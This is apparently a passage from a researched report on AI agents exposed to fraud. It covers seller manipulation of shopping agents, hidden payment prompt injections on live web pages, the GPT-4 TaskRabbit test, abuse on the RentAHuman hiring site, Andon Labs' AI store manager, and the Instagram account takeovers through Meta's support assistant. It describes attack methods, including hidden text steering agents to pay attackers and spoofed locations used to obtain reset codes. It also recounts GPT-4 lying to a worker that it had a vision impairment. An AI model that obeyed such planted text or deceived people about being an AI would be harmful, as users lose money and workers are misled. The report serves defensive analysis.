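### Persuasive sellers and the order of offers

A seller can also influence an agent openly, by making false claims about a product or being the first to make an offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, lets researchers study this without risking anyone's money. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, sometimes negotiates, and pays. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can measure how much worse off a poor choice leaves them.

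Sellers could manipulate some models much more easily than others. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by making a better offer.

A preference for the first offer is hard to detect in any single purchase. The offer contains no malicious text for a filter to find, the seller is genuine, and the price may be well within the user's limit. A user asked to approve the purchase sees an acceptable offer and may never learn that a better one arrived a minute later. An application could wait for several offers and shuffle them before the model reads them. The model might still favour whichever offer it reads first, but sellers would no longer gain from responding quickly. The application's developer would have to add this step, and a marketplace that sells priority placement would have a reason to prefer the bias.

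Fake shops also exploit the agent's ordinary judgement. If a user asks for the cheapest camera, a fraudulent site with a low price and a working checkout gives the agent a sensible reason to pay, even without a hidden instruction. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss a fake shop whose page contains none. Preventing that payment requires checking who receives the money, for instance against a list of approved sellers.

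### Payment injections on live websites

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used the company's Gemini model to assess whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

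The rest included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found little sophistication, and several of the malicious pages looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also omits most social media, where scammers might well prefer to post.

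The security company Forcepoint reported the PayPal case. Google's post describes no attack on PayPal or any other payment service. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both reports, which makes them easy to confuse, but it correctly credits the PayPal case to Forcepoint.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, is Forcepoint's original account. One page had an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, containing a PayPal link, a $5,000 amount and directions for completing the payment. Another page's metadata, the descriptive tags meant for software, directed agents towards a donation through the payment company Stripe.

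Sewani concludes from the exact amount and directions that the PayPal text was meant for immediate use. That may be right, but precise instructions are easy to write, and Sewani identifies no victim and no agent that followed them. Forcepoint's ten examples also include a page that asked for a poem about corn, so not everyone who hides such text intends a serious crime. The PayPal attack could have worked only on an agent that read HTML comments, had access to a PayPal account, and could send $5,000 without anyone stopping it.

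Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found attempts at unauthorised transactions on live pages. It ranks attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders can rarely see which ones worked. In a related case, a page with a scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 attempts at prompt injection, aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Approval would have shown the scam to human buyers. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a working review system.

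The most plausible payment scam so far asked for only $3. The security company Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code). The attackers filled the page with search terms so that coding agents looking for help would find it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that hidden text presented a licence key as the way to fix an error and directed the agent to pay the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. According to SC Media, the site also asked human visitors for money.

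The low price makes this a better scam than the $5,000 request. Developers do pay for software licences, so the purchase fits the agent's task, and $3 is below almost any spending limit or threshold for asking the user's approval. Few people would try to recover $3. Restricting which payees the agent could pay would have blocked the purchase.

Zscaler's second case was a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform that imitated the real service DeBank. SecurityWeek describes it as typosquatting, the use of a web address that resembles a genuine one. As with the fake library, the attackers combined a convincing site with hidden text for agents. An agent that trusted the site could recommend it to a user, who might then send money there themselves.

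It is unclear whether anyone lost money. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses from Zscaler's two cases, but it is a machine-written summary and gives no victim or amount. A live scam page is evidence only of an attempt. Confirming a loss would require a record of an agent's payment. One might be available for the fake licence key, because many cryptocurrencies record transfers publicly, but an investigator would still have to distinguish agents' payments from those of human developers who fell for the same page.

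The reference list of an article by the security company Rescana includes a LinkedIn post about a much larger reported loss. According to the post's title, Morse code tricked AI agents into wiring $175,000 in cryptocurrency. The claim is technically believable because encoding an instruction is a known way to get it past filters that look for ordinary words. The title leaves out who lost the money, which agents were involved and whether anyone recovered it.

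## Agents that hire people through gig-work platforms

The best-known case of an agent hiring a person comes from a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. The research group ARC Evals (now METR) ran the test, and the worker came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

### The TaskRabbit test

The job involved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a record of the exchange, shows that staff had decided in advance that GPT-4 should hire someone. In the prompt, they told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to get a person to open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Staff also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name (Mary Brown), an email account, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it.

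GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed, then described the resulting page in text. The model wrote the job posting, offered $20, chose a worker and sent an email address and password for the new account. The worker soon reported that the account was ready.

When GPT-4 tried to log in and check, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It reasoned that it could hand the problem to another copy of itself, which would have been equally unable to solve it. A researcher replaced this reasoning with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot, received the answer, and got another puzzle. The worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

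The worker solved that puzzle too. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before going back to enter the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again, so they ended the test.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay by thinkingaides, disputes the popular story that GPT-4 decided by itself to trick a worker into getting it past a CAPTCHA. It correctly points out that staff supplied the payment card, that the worker had finished the assigned job before the question about robots came up, and that the attempt failed. But the essay also puts the word "lie" in quotation marks, which is too generous to the model. The researcher hinted that GPT-4 should ask the worker for more help. GPT-4 came up with the false answer itself, although staff had given it a person's name to use.

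ARC Evals allowed this sort of help because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those models had at the time, but it stopped allowing the help in later tests. Agents have operated browsers by themselves since at least early 2025, when Operator bought Fowler's eggs, and by 2026 one had interviewed job applicants over video calls.

### How RentAHuman works

TaskRabbit's customers are normally people. RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alex Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, is a marketplace for agents. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, describes how a job proceeds:

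1. A developer connects an agent to the site through MCP or through an ordinary programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the site directly.
2. The agent searches a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them or post a task, which the site calls a bounty.
3. Workers apply, and the agent chooses among them.
4. The site holds the pay in escrow, so the agent can't spend it elsewhere and the worker can't collect it yet.
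5. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photo with a time stamp or location data.
6. The agent's software checks the proof and, if it accepts it, triggers the payment in cryptocurrency, through Stripe or as credits on the site.

The person who set up the agent may never see the posting, the applicants or the proof that the work was done. People can also use RentAHuman directly, and its home page now advertises services that would suit a human customer, such as user testing and putting a sign on a busy corner.

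That page also claims more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries, but listing oneself is free, so a profile is weak evidence that its owner has found work. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported about 81,000 registered workers and 80 active agents soon after the launch. Becher put the totals at 590,000 workers and 11,300 active bounties by March, or roughly 50 workers per bounty.

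Nobody seems to have a reliable count of finished jobs. Tani put the number at more than 5,500 in March. HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle* gives an estimate of about 1,000 from the site's other founder, who said he had no tools for accurate tracking. The estimates may come from different weeks.

### Whether the posters are really agents

Early visitors had trouble finding the autonomous customers that the site advertised. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers offered his time for as little as $5 an hour and got almost no response. According to Becher, Rogers described the site as a "circular AI hype machine" in which people closely directed supposedly independent bots to promote their own AI companies. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* also found that people often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks.

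The best data on agents that hire people through gig-work platforms comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The two independent researchers downloaded all 303 postings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, the oldest from 5 February. RentAHuman's server gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. Judging by these identifiers, 204 postings came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The last two, which the researchers call programmatic channels, account for 99 postings, or 32.7%.

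Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound because a program that controls an ordinary browser looks like a website user. The figure is a lower bound for automated postings but not for postings by AI agents, because a person can use an API key or tell an agent connected through MCP exactly what to post.

There are further signs of automation. The median gap between programmatic postings was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for postings made on the website. One MCP account posted 20 tasks under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many postings had near-identical titles. Some gave workers a web address for results that refers to the poster's own computer, which a person writing by hand would have little reason to include.

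A short script with no AI in it could also produce all of this. Some postings are written in an agent's voice, including a $90 request for a robot shell with the line "I need a body", but a person could write that as a joke. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out people behind the MCP accounts. The share of postings made programmatically fell from about 39% in the launch week to 24.3% afterwards, which suggests that many of the early automated postings came from enthusiasts trying something new.

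### Abuse in the 303 postings

The two researchers separately judged whether each posting was relevant to security, then settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They sorted the abuse into six classes.

| Class | Postings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email and phone accounts in bulk |
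| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's professional profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account, with places for up to 500 workers |
| Help with one-time codes | 1 | $60 | A request for someone with telecoms and security skills |
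| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's referral link |

In their abstract, Mehta and Deshkumar give $25 as the median price of the abusive work, but the calculation in the body of the paper covers all the postings, abusive or not, except two joke offers of about $1 million. Most of the abusive work cost less than $25.

Some of these postings are clearly harmful. The interview job offered $1,800 for 30 hours of impersonating someone in interviews and daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Another posting offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. The researchers compare it to recruiting money mules, people who pass on stolen funds for a fee.

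The largest class, reconnaissance, is harder to judge. Seven of its 12 postings came from one automated system that asked workers to phone the library. Another posting asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The researchers count these because the same method could collect information about a building or person that someone wanted to harm. This is a reasonable warning about what the site makes possible, but nobody has shown that the library calls hurt anyone. A more worrying posting asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and make contact in person.

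Mehta and Deshkumar found the clearest evidence of people using the site's automation with bad intentions, and only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond what their principals wanted. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently connected from a code editor, posted seven software and design jobs. The developer may have asked the assistant to hire people, or may not have known it was doing so. The researchers found no case of an agent hiring someone because of a prompt injection.

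Abuse on hiring sites is also older than AI agents. Earlier studies cited by the researchers found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk or solving CAPTCHAs. The researchers found a lower share on RentAHuman, so agents haven't obviously made the problem more common. RentAHuman adds an interface that lets software recruit people without a human recruiter.

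### Seven screening rules and some inconsistent counts

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules and ran them on the same postings. The rules look for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the site
- help with login codes
- confidentiality or impersonation
- many places at low pay
- paid follows on social media

Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings. The researchers had judged 51 of these to be abusive, and the other was a false positive. The rule about many places at low pay flagged the most postings, 35.

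A simple filter could evidently have caught much of this abuse, because the posters made no effort to hide it. But the single false positive probably understates how often the filter would flag legitimate postings. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling all the postings, then tested the rules on those same postings. They argue that labelling first prevents circularity, but it only stops the rules from influencing the labels; the labels could still influence the rules. They also excluded obvious test and spam postings from the false-positive count. A better test would use new postings, preferably written by people trying to evade the filter.

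Some of the paper's counts don't agree. The six classes add up to 35 postings, but the rules flagged 51 that the researchers had labelled abusive, which leaves at least 16 without a class. The abusive share was therefore about 12% or about 17%, depending on which number is right. The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. These discrepancies cast little doubt on the individual postings, but they make the percentages too uncertain to quote as precise rates.

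The sample is also narrow, covering one site over about two weeks, with no data for two of the days. Of the postings, 57.1% date from the first five days. The researchers could see what posters asked for, but not their private messages with workers, so they don't know how many of the abusive jobs workers carried out. Workers had filled only 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, and the paper's table implies even fewer.

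The 12,049 figure also appeared on RentAHuman's home page as its total number of bounties, at a time when the researchers could find only 303. They attribute the difference to the site counting places for workers, so that one posting with 500 places added 500 to the total. If the 11,300 active bounties reported in March were counted the same way, the number of separate tasks was much smaller than 11,300.

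### Workers who see only one piece

In February, workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was hiring them. Each posting had a field for the type of poster, but it was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Names were also unreliable, since one account had used three. Techlusive's *AI can now hire humans?* (2026) mentions reports that an early flaw in the site allowed impersonation. The operators apparently fixed it.

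Knowing that the customer is an agent wouldn't tell a worker what the job is for. Someone recruiting an accomplice usually has to reveal part of the plan, and the accomplice can refuse or call the police. An agent, or a person using one, can divide the plan into jobs that each look ordinary. Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a scenario in which one worker opens verified accounts and another uses them in professional meetings, with neither aware of the other. They also describe a worker who phones an organisation with a prepared script and believes the call is a survey, when the answers will be used for fraud. They present both as possible combinations of things they saw, and didn't observe a complete scheme.

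*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and dealing with people face to face, and so becomes capable of physical crime. The argument applies to Fiverr and Upwork as much as to RentAHuman, so closing one site wouldn't remove the risk. It assumes that the agent can find willing workers, check their results from a photo and coordinate several jobs. That may be harder than it sounds, given how few places workers filled in February.

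If a scheme like this went ahead, investigators would probably find the worker first, because the worker's face would be on the security camera and their phone number in the call log. HCAMag points out that the customer may be a program that an anonymous developer runs from another country and pays for in cryptocurrency. It also warns that someone who took over an agent's account could use it to send people to a place the attacker chose.

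Workers also risk not being paid, even with escrow. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did so, and sent a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment was due from escrow, but the poster had already gained a follower. Mehta and Deshkumar believe this is widespread because 35 of the 37 postings marked "completed" showed no filled places. That is suspicious, although some posters may have used "completed" to close a task they no longer wanted. The only direct evidence is the researcher's attempt, which was for a type of job with a median pay of $1.

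### Andon Market as an employer

Andon Labs runs the AI agents with the best-documented record as employers. One of them, Luna, sought people to assemble furniture, stock shelves and clean at Andon Market, the company's San Francisco shop. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that Luna took five minutes to set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and post the job. About 100 people applied. Luna interviewed 20 of them over Google Meet for 5 to 15 minutes each and did most of the talking. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

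When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. This was a more honest answer than GPT-4 gave the TaskRabbit worker, but Luna hadn't volunteered this information, and Vedomosti reports that many applicants remained convinced they had spoken to a person.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* refers to three hires and quotes one who works part-time. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they have protections that workers on RentAHuman lack. A separate monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company's staff when Luna breaks a rule.

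In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, Luna, an AI store manager, had become the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Staff told Luna to search its memory for policies and then asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out (NDTV, *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*).

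The dismissal is weak evidence that Luna would fire anyone unprompted, because asking a manager to look up the rules and then say whether a particular employee is still a good fit strongly suggests the answer. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

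Luna could also be intrusive. After seeing an employee on a phone during a quiet period, it tightened the staff handbook's rules on phone use. Petersson told NBC that this felt "dystopian", according to Moneywise. SUCCESS adds that Luna reviewed security camera footage, and claims that it paid female employees $2 an hour less than a male one. No other account confirms the pay gap. With so few employees, a difference in duties might explain it, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) mentions that one attendant was the store lead.

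Another reported error is an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shop. The source, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), is a machine-written summary that attributes it to system errors and gives few details. A person checking job offers before they went out would probably have caught it.

An agent handled the whole process of hiring a barista for Andon Labs' Stockholm café. It advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, Fortune reports. It had more trouble with suppliers, because many Swedish companies ask for BankID, a digital identity that only a person can hold. According to Vedomosti, this raised the café's costs, and the agent took a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of finding the cheapest supplier.

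### How much of this is publicity

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs, the startup behind it, and admits that his own article contributes to that marketing. The firing supports his view, since Andon Labs promoted it as a first even though its own staff had prompted the decision and carried it out. On RentAHuman, one of the first widely shared tasks paid $100 for holding a sign in public that said an AI had paid for it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick".

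This seems mostly right about demand in the first half of 2026. There is little sign that agents independently needed many people, and a good deal of evidence that their developers wanted attention. Petersson expects demand to grow. He told Time that AI systems will create great economic value but "will be bottlenecked by physical labour". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but as agents get better at office work, the physical tasks they can't do will hold them back more.

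Publicity doesn't explain the fraud, however. Requests for bulk email accounts with shared passwords wouldn't promote a startup, and one of those jobs drew 87 applicants. Fraudsters need a site with many willing workers and little screening, whether or not the other customers are autonomous agents. The hype may even have helped them by drawing hundreds of thousands of people to a site with few legitimate jobs.

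### Safeguards on hiring platforms

RentAHuman could give workers better information about who posts tasks without relying on the posters' honesty. Its server already records whether a task arrived through the website, the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing this to workers, along with an accurate label for the type of poster. An agent that posts through the website by controlling a browser would still look like a person. But a label from the site is more dependable than asking the agent, since GPT-4 denied being a robot when a TaskRabbit worker asked.

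The researchers propose their seven screening rules as a minimum, along with trained classifiers to catch reworded requests, limits on how fast one account can post, and human approval of job postings above a set price or number of openings. Standard defences against bots wouldn't help much, because these agents use the interface that the site built for them, and the abuse shows only in what they ask people to do.

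Screening each posting separately can't detect a scheme divided into harmless pieces. A site would have to compare the jobs that one customer posts over time and link accounts that share a payment source. RentAHuman would be better placed to do this than any single worker. A careful criminal could still spread the jobs over several sites, so that no single site has a record of them all.

To prevent unpaid work, Mehta and Deshkumar want escrow to stop a poster from closing a task after people have applied, unless the poster pays or formally rejects them. A dishonest poster could still take the work and then reject the applicant. A stricter rule would forbid posters from asking for any part of the job before they accept someone.

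Disclosure and screening work better if a named person is responsible for each agent that hires. A worker at Andon Market can complain to Andon Labs, whose staff can overrule Luna. A worker hired by an anonymous customer on RentAHuman may be able to contact only the site. RentAHuman advises customers to check that a worker's profile is verified before hiring, and workers have at least as much reason to want customers verified. Such a requirement can also make ordinary business harder, as BankID did for an agent whose owners were easy to identify.

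A one-time identity check is also not enough. RentAHuman had a "certified" mark in February, and the researchers found it on several of the abusive postings. Some of the abusive postings offered to buy accounts that other people had verified, so a fraudster could pass a one-time check by hiring someone to take it. Checking again when a customer asks for a hundred workers, or changes the account that pays them, would make someone else's identity less useful to a fraudster.

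## Agents that can reset passwords or read reset codes

Instead of buying a verified account, a fraudster can steal one, often by posing as its locked-out owner during account recovery.

A company can use an AI agent as support staff for account recovery, which lets anyone, including a thief, ask it for help with an account. Users can also let their own agents read the inbox where reset links and codes arrive. In 2026, hackers used a company's support agent to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. The evidence about users' own agents comes mostly from demonstrations by security researchers.

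### Why recovery is the weakest way into an account

A typical website handles a forgotten password like this:

1. Someone at the login page reports a forgotten password and enters a username, email address or phone number.
2. The site looks up the recovery address, meaning the email address or phone number on file for that account, and sends it a link or a short code.
3. The person opens the link or types in the code.
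4. The site lets that person choose a new password.

During a password reset, the site checks only whether the person can read messages sent to the recovery address, and it treats anyone who can as the account's owner. Anyone who controls that address, or can get the site to change it, therefore controls the account. A strong password does not prevent this because the reset replaces it.

Many people use one mailbox as the recovery address for nearly all their accounts, including those at shops that have their card on file. A thief who can read that mailbox can reset the passwords to all of those accounts, except where a site asks for a second proof of identity.

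People also lose access to their mailboxes, for instance when they leave a job, so sites have to accept other evidence. An attacker can then pick whichever recovery route is easiest. According to Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026), if an Instagram account contains photos of its owner, the person records a video selfie, turning their head so the system can check that they are real. If it contains none, Meta, Instagram's parent company, asks for the email address or phone number used to register and the type of device used to create the account. A stranger has a fair chance of guessing whether that was an iPhone or an Android phone.

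Stricter identity checks would lock out more of a site's real users. As an invented example, suppose a site receives a million recovery requests a month, 1% of them from impostors, and its checks let through 2% of the impostors and turn away 5% of the real owners. Impostors would steal 200 accounts, while 49,500 owners would stay locked out. A company in that position might want an agent that gets people back into their accounts quickly. Meta said its automated agents had raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article based partly on internal Meta documents.

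### The Instagram takeovers

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram and promised that it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta extended the assistant to all accounts in March 2026, with the power to reset passwords. In the March announcement, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta also said that its AI could prevent takeovers by noticing when a login from a new location was followed by a password change and profile edits.

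Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the most detailed official account of what went wrong with High Touch Support (HTS), an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. A user could ask HTS to email them a password reset link. Meta's software was supposed to check that the email address belonged to the account before sending the link, but because of a bug, it sent links to addresses that had never been associated with the account. A stranger who received one could choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication (2FA).

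Taking over an Instagram account required little skill. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which a hacker made their connection appear to come from near the owner's home town, then asked Meta's AI assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, which the hacker could use to reset the password without needing the owner's old password or mailbox. TechCrunch confirmed that the hacker's mailbox had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

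MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) points out that Meta seems to have used location as evidence of ownership. Location is weak evidence because it is easy to fake, and even a real location doesn't distinguish the owner from other people in the same town. Faking it may also have kept the takeovers from looking like the suspicious logins that Meta had said its AI would detect.

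The hackers took over the Obama White House's account, unused since 2017, and posted pro-Iranian material on it. They also took over the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Many of the hackers probably wanted the usernames, because short ones sell for high prices. They changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, according to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw.

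Meta told Maine's attorney general that the incident had affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek explains that this figure is an upper bound. Meta counted accounts without 2FA where someone had reset the password through HTS and an outsider had probably logged in. Some of those resets may have been made by genuine owners using the tool as Meta intended. Isaac and Tan give a larger number, about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000. They don't explain the other 14,000. Hackers may have reset those passwords and then been unable to log in because of 2FA.

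Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, dates the misuse from 17 April to 31 May. Over those 45 days, an average of about 450 accounts were taken over each day, though the takeovers were probably concentrated towards the end, when instructions were circulating widely. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March. Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, the day Krebs on Security says word began spreading across several Telegram channels, so the publicity may have alerted the company before its own monitoring did.

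### How Meta responded

On 31 May Meta disabled HTS and cancelled the reset links that hackers had obtained through the bug. It then put every affected account behind an extra security check and told the owners to reset their passwords. In the letter, the company promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems in its other products. By 12 June it was telling users that it had fixed the bug. It also warned them that an intruder might have reached any Facebook or Threads account linked to their Instagram account.

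The internal documents suggest that Meta's response was narrower. According to Isaac and Tan, Meta's staff agreed to leave every product running and pause one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". That experiment may be the tool Meta told the attorneys general it had disabled, in which case the two accounts are consistent. But the documents also state that all other entry points to Meta's AI support would remain available.

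The fix may not have worked immediately. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone announced on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. But some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed that day, and hackers selling a method have a reason to claim it still works.

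As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised Meta over the takeovers, and no lawsuit about them seems to have drawn attention. An older case shows a difficulty such a lawsuit could face. Users argued in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that Meta had broken its promises by cutting support staff and then doing nothing for people whose accounts hackers had taken. They cited a letter from state attorneys general which said takeover complaints had risen by 270% to 740% in one year. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the claims in January 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a promise in the terms of service that Meta had broken. He allowed them to file an amended complaint.

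The only sign of a relaunch is a Swedish article, Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, which reports that Meta is about to bring the same function to more countries. It is unclear whether HTS has returned with a working check or Meta is expanding one of the products it never switched off.

### A bug in the code or a chatbot that believed a stranger

Meta said the AI did not cause the failure. The company wrote that HTS "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed, but not because of the AI agent.

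Many journalists instead wrote that hackers had fooled the chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot into giving them control. In a Reuters report published by Inside Retail, experts linked the case to prompt injection.

In the videos, the hackers made a plain request, much like one a real owner with a new email address would make. They didn't hide any text or invent an elaborate story, so "tricked" seems too strong. This fits Meta's explanation fairly well. If the model's job was to pass the request along and the back-end software's job was to refuse it, the fault was in the software, though a more sceptical model might have helped by chance. A programmer could have found the fault with an ordinary test, by requesting a reset for an address that isn't on the account and seeing whether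 the system refuses.

Suppose instead that the journalists are right and Meta let the model decide who owned an account. Training would not make the model good at this, because the owner and the thief can type the same sentence. A model trained to be more suspicious would reject more real owners, and a thief could try again with a more convincing story.

The fix is much the same in both cases. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". This fits Meta's letter, because the bug it describes is the missing control. Borecraft's *Instagram's AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers' passwords* (2026), a post on a small technology blog, recommends treating the agent as an untrusted caller, with no more authority than the stranger chatting with it.

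The two explanations differ in how much else needs repair. If Meta's programmers made one mistake, they can correct it and switch the tool back on. If Meta gave the model decisions that no model should make, then the model's other powers, such as changing a phone number or turning off 2FA, need the same scrutiny. Meta's promise to review its other recovery systems suggests that it didn't rule out the second explanation.

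Meta says the tool should have rejected any address that wasn't already on the account. This would have stopped the hackers, but it would also shut out the people who most need help, those who have lost their old mailbox. They can use Instagram's video selfie route. According to Infobae, if Meta approves the video, it sends a reset link to a secure address the person supplies, which can be new. So a recovery system can safely accept a new address if the person first passes another check. However, MacRumors reports that the assistant did ask for a selfie in some cases, and that hackers got past it using AI.

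### Whether two-factor authentication protected anyone

IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* notes that reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication (2FA) prevented the account takeovers. Engadget, citing security researchers, wrote that hackers could take over accounts even with 2FA turned on. But according to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video said their method had failed on every account with a second login step. Meta's letter is consistent with their account.

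Some of the confusion may come from the word "code". Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication (2FA). The assistant did send a code to the new address, but that code proved only that the hacker could read their own mailbox. If Instagram sent its 2FA codes to the same address, changing it would defeat both protections. However, the 2FA methods Infobae lists are an authenticator app, text messages and WhatsApp.

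2FA probably did keep the hackers out, although they could still have changed the password of an owner who had it. Meta's total of 20,225 doesn't show whether 2FA stopped them, because the company left accounts with 2FA out of the count. The hackers' statement is better evidence than it might seem, since people showing off a method are more likely to exaggerate its power than admit its limits.

### Chatbots and human help desks

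Human help desks do not always verify a caller's identity, though The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have done so before adding an email address. In July 2025 Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued Cognizant, the company that ran its IT help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleged that a criminal phoned and asked for passwords, that the staff gave them out without checking who was calling, and that the attack caused about $380 million in damage. Cognizant denied responsibility and said Clorox had hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

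Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that criminals can talk human support staff into giving them someone else's account, and that chatbots are just as eager to help.

Attacks on the two kinds of help desk differ in scale. A criminal who deceives an employee usually gets into one account or one company, and has to start again with the next person who answers the phone. The hackers who found the Instagram flaw could use it at any hour, on one account after another, and so could anyone who watched the video. They could also practise without worrying that someone would recognise their voice. A person who had taken dozens of similar calls in one shift might have become suspicious, but HTS apparently handled each conversation separately.

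Software is also faster to fix than staff habits. Once Meta found the bug, it could switch the tool off for everybody the same day. A company whose staff skip identity checks has to retrain all of them, and some will skip the checks again when they are busy or a caller sounds upset.

### When a user's own agent can read the inbox

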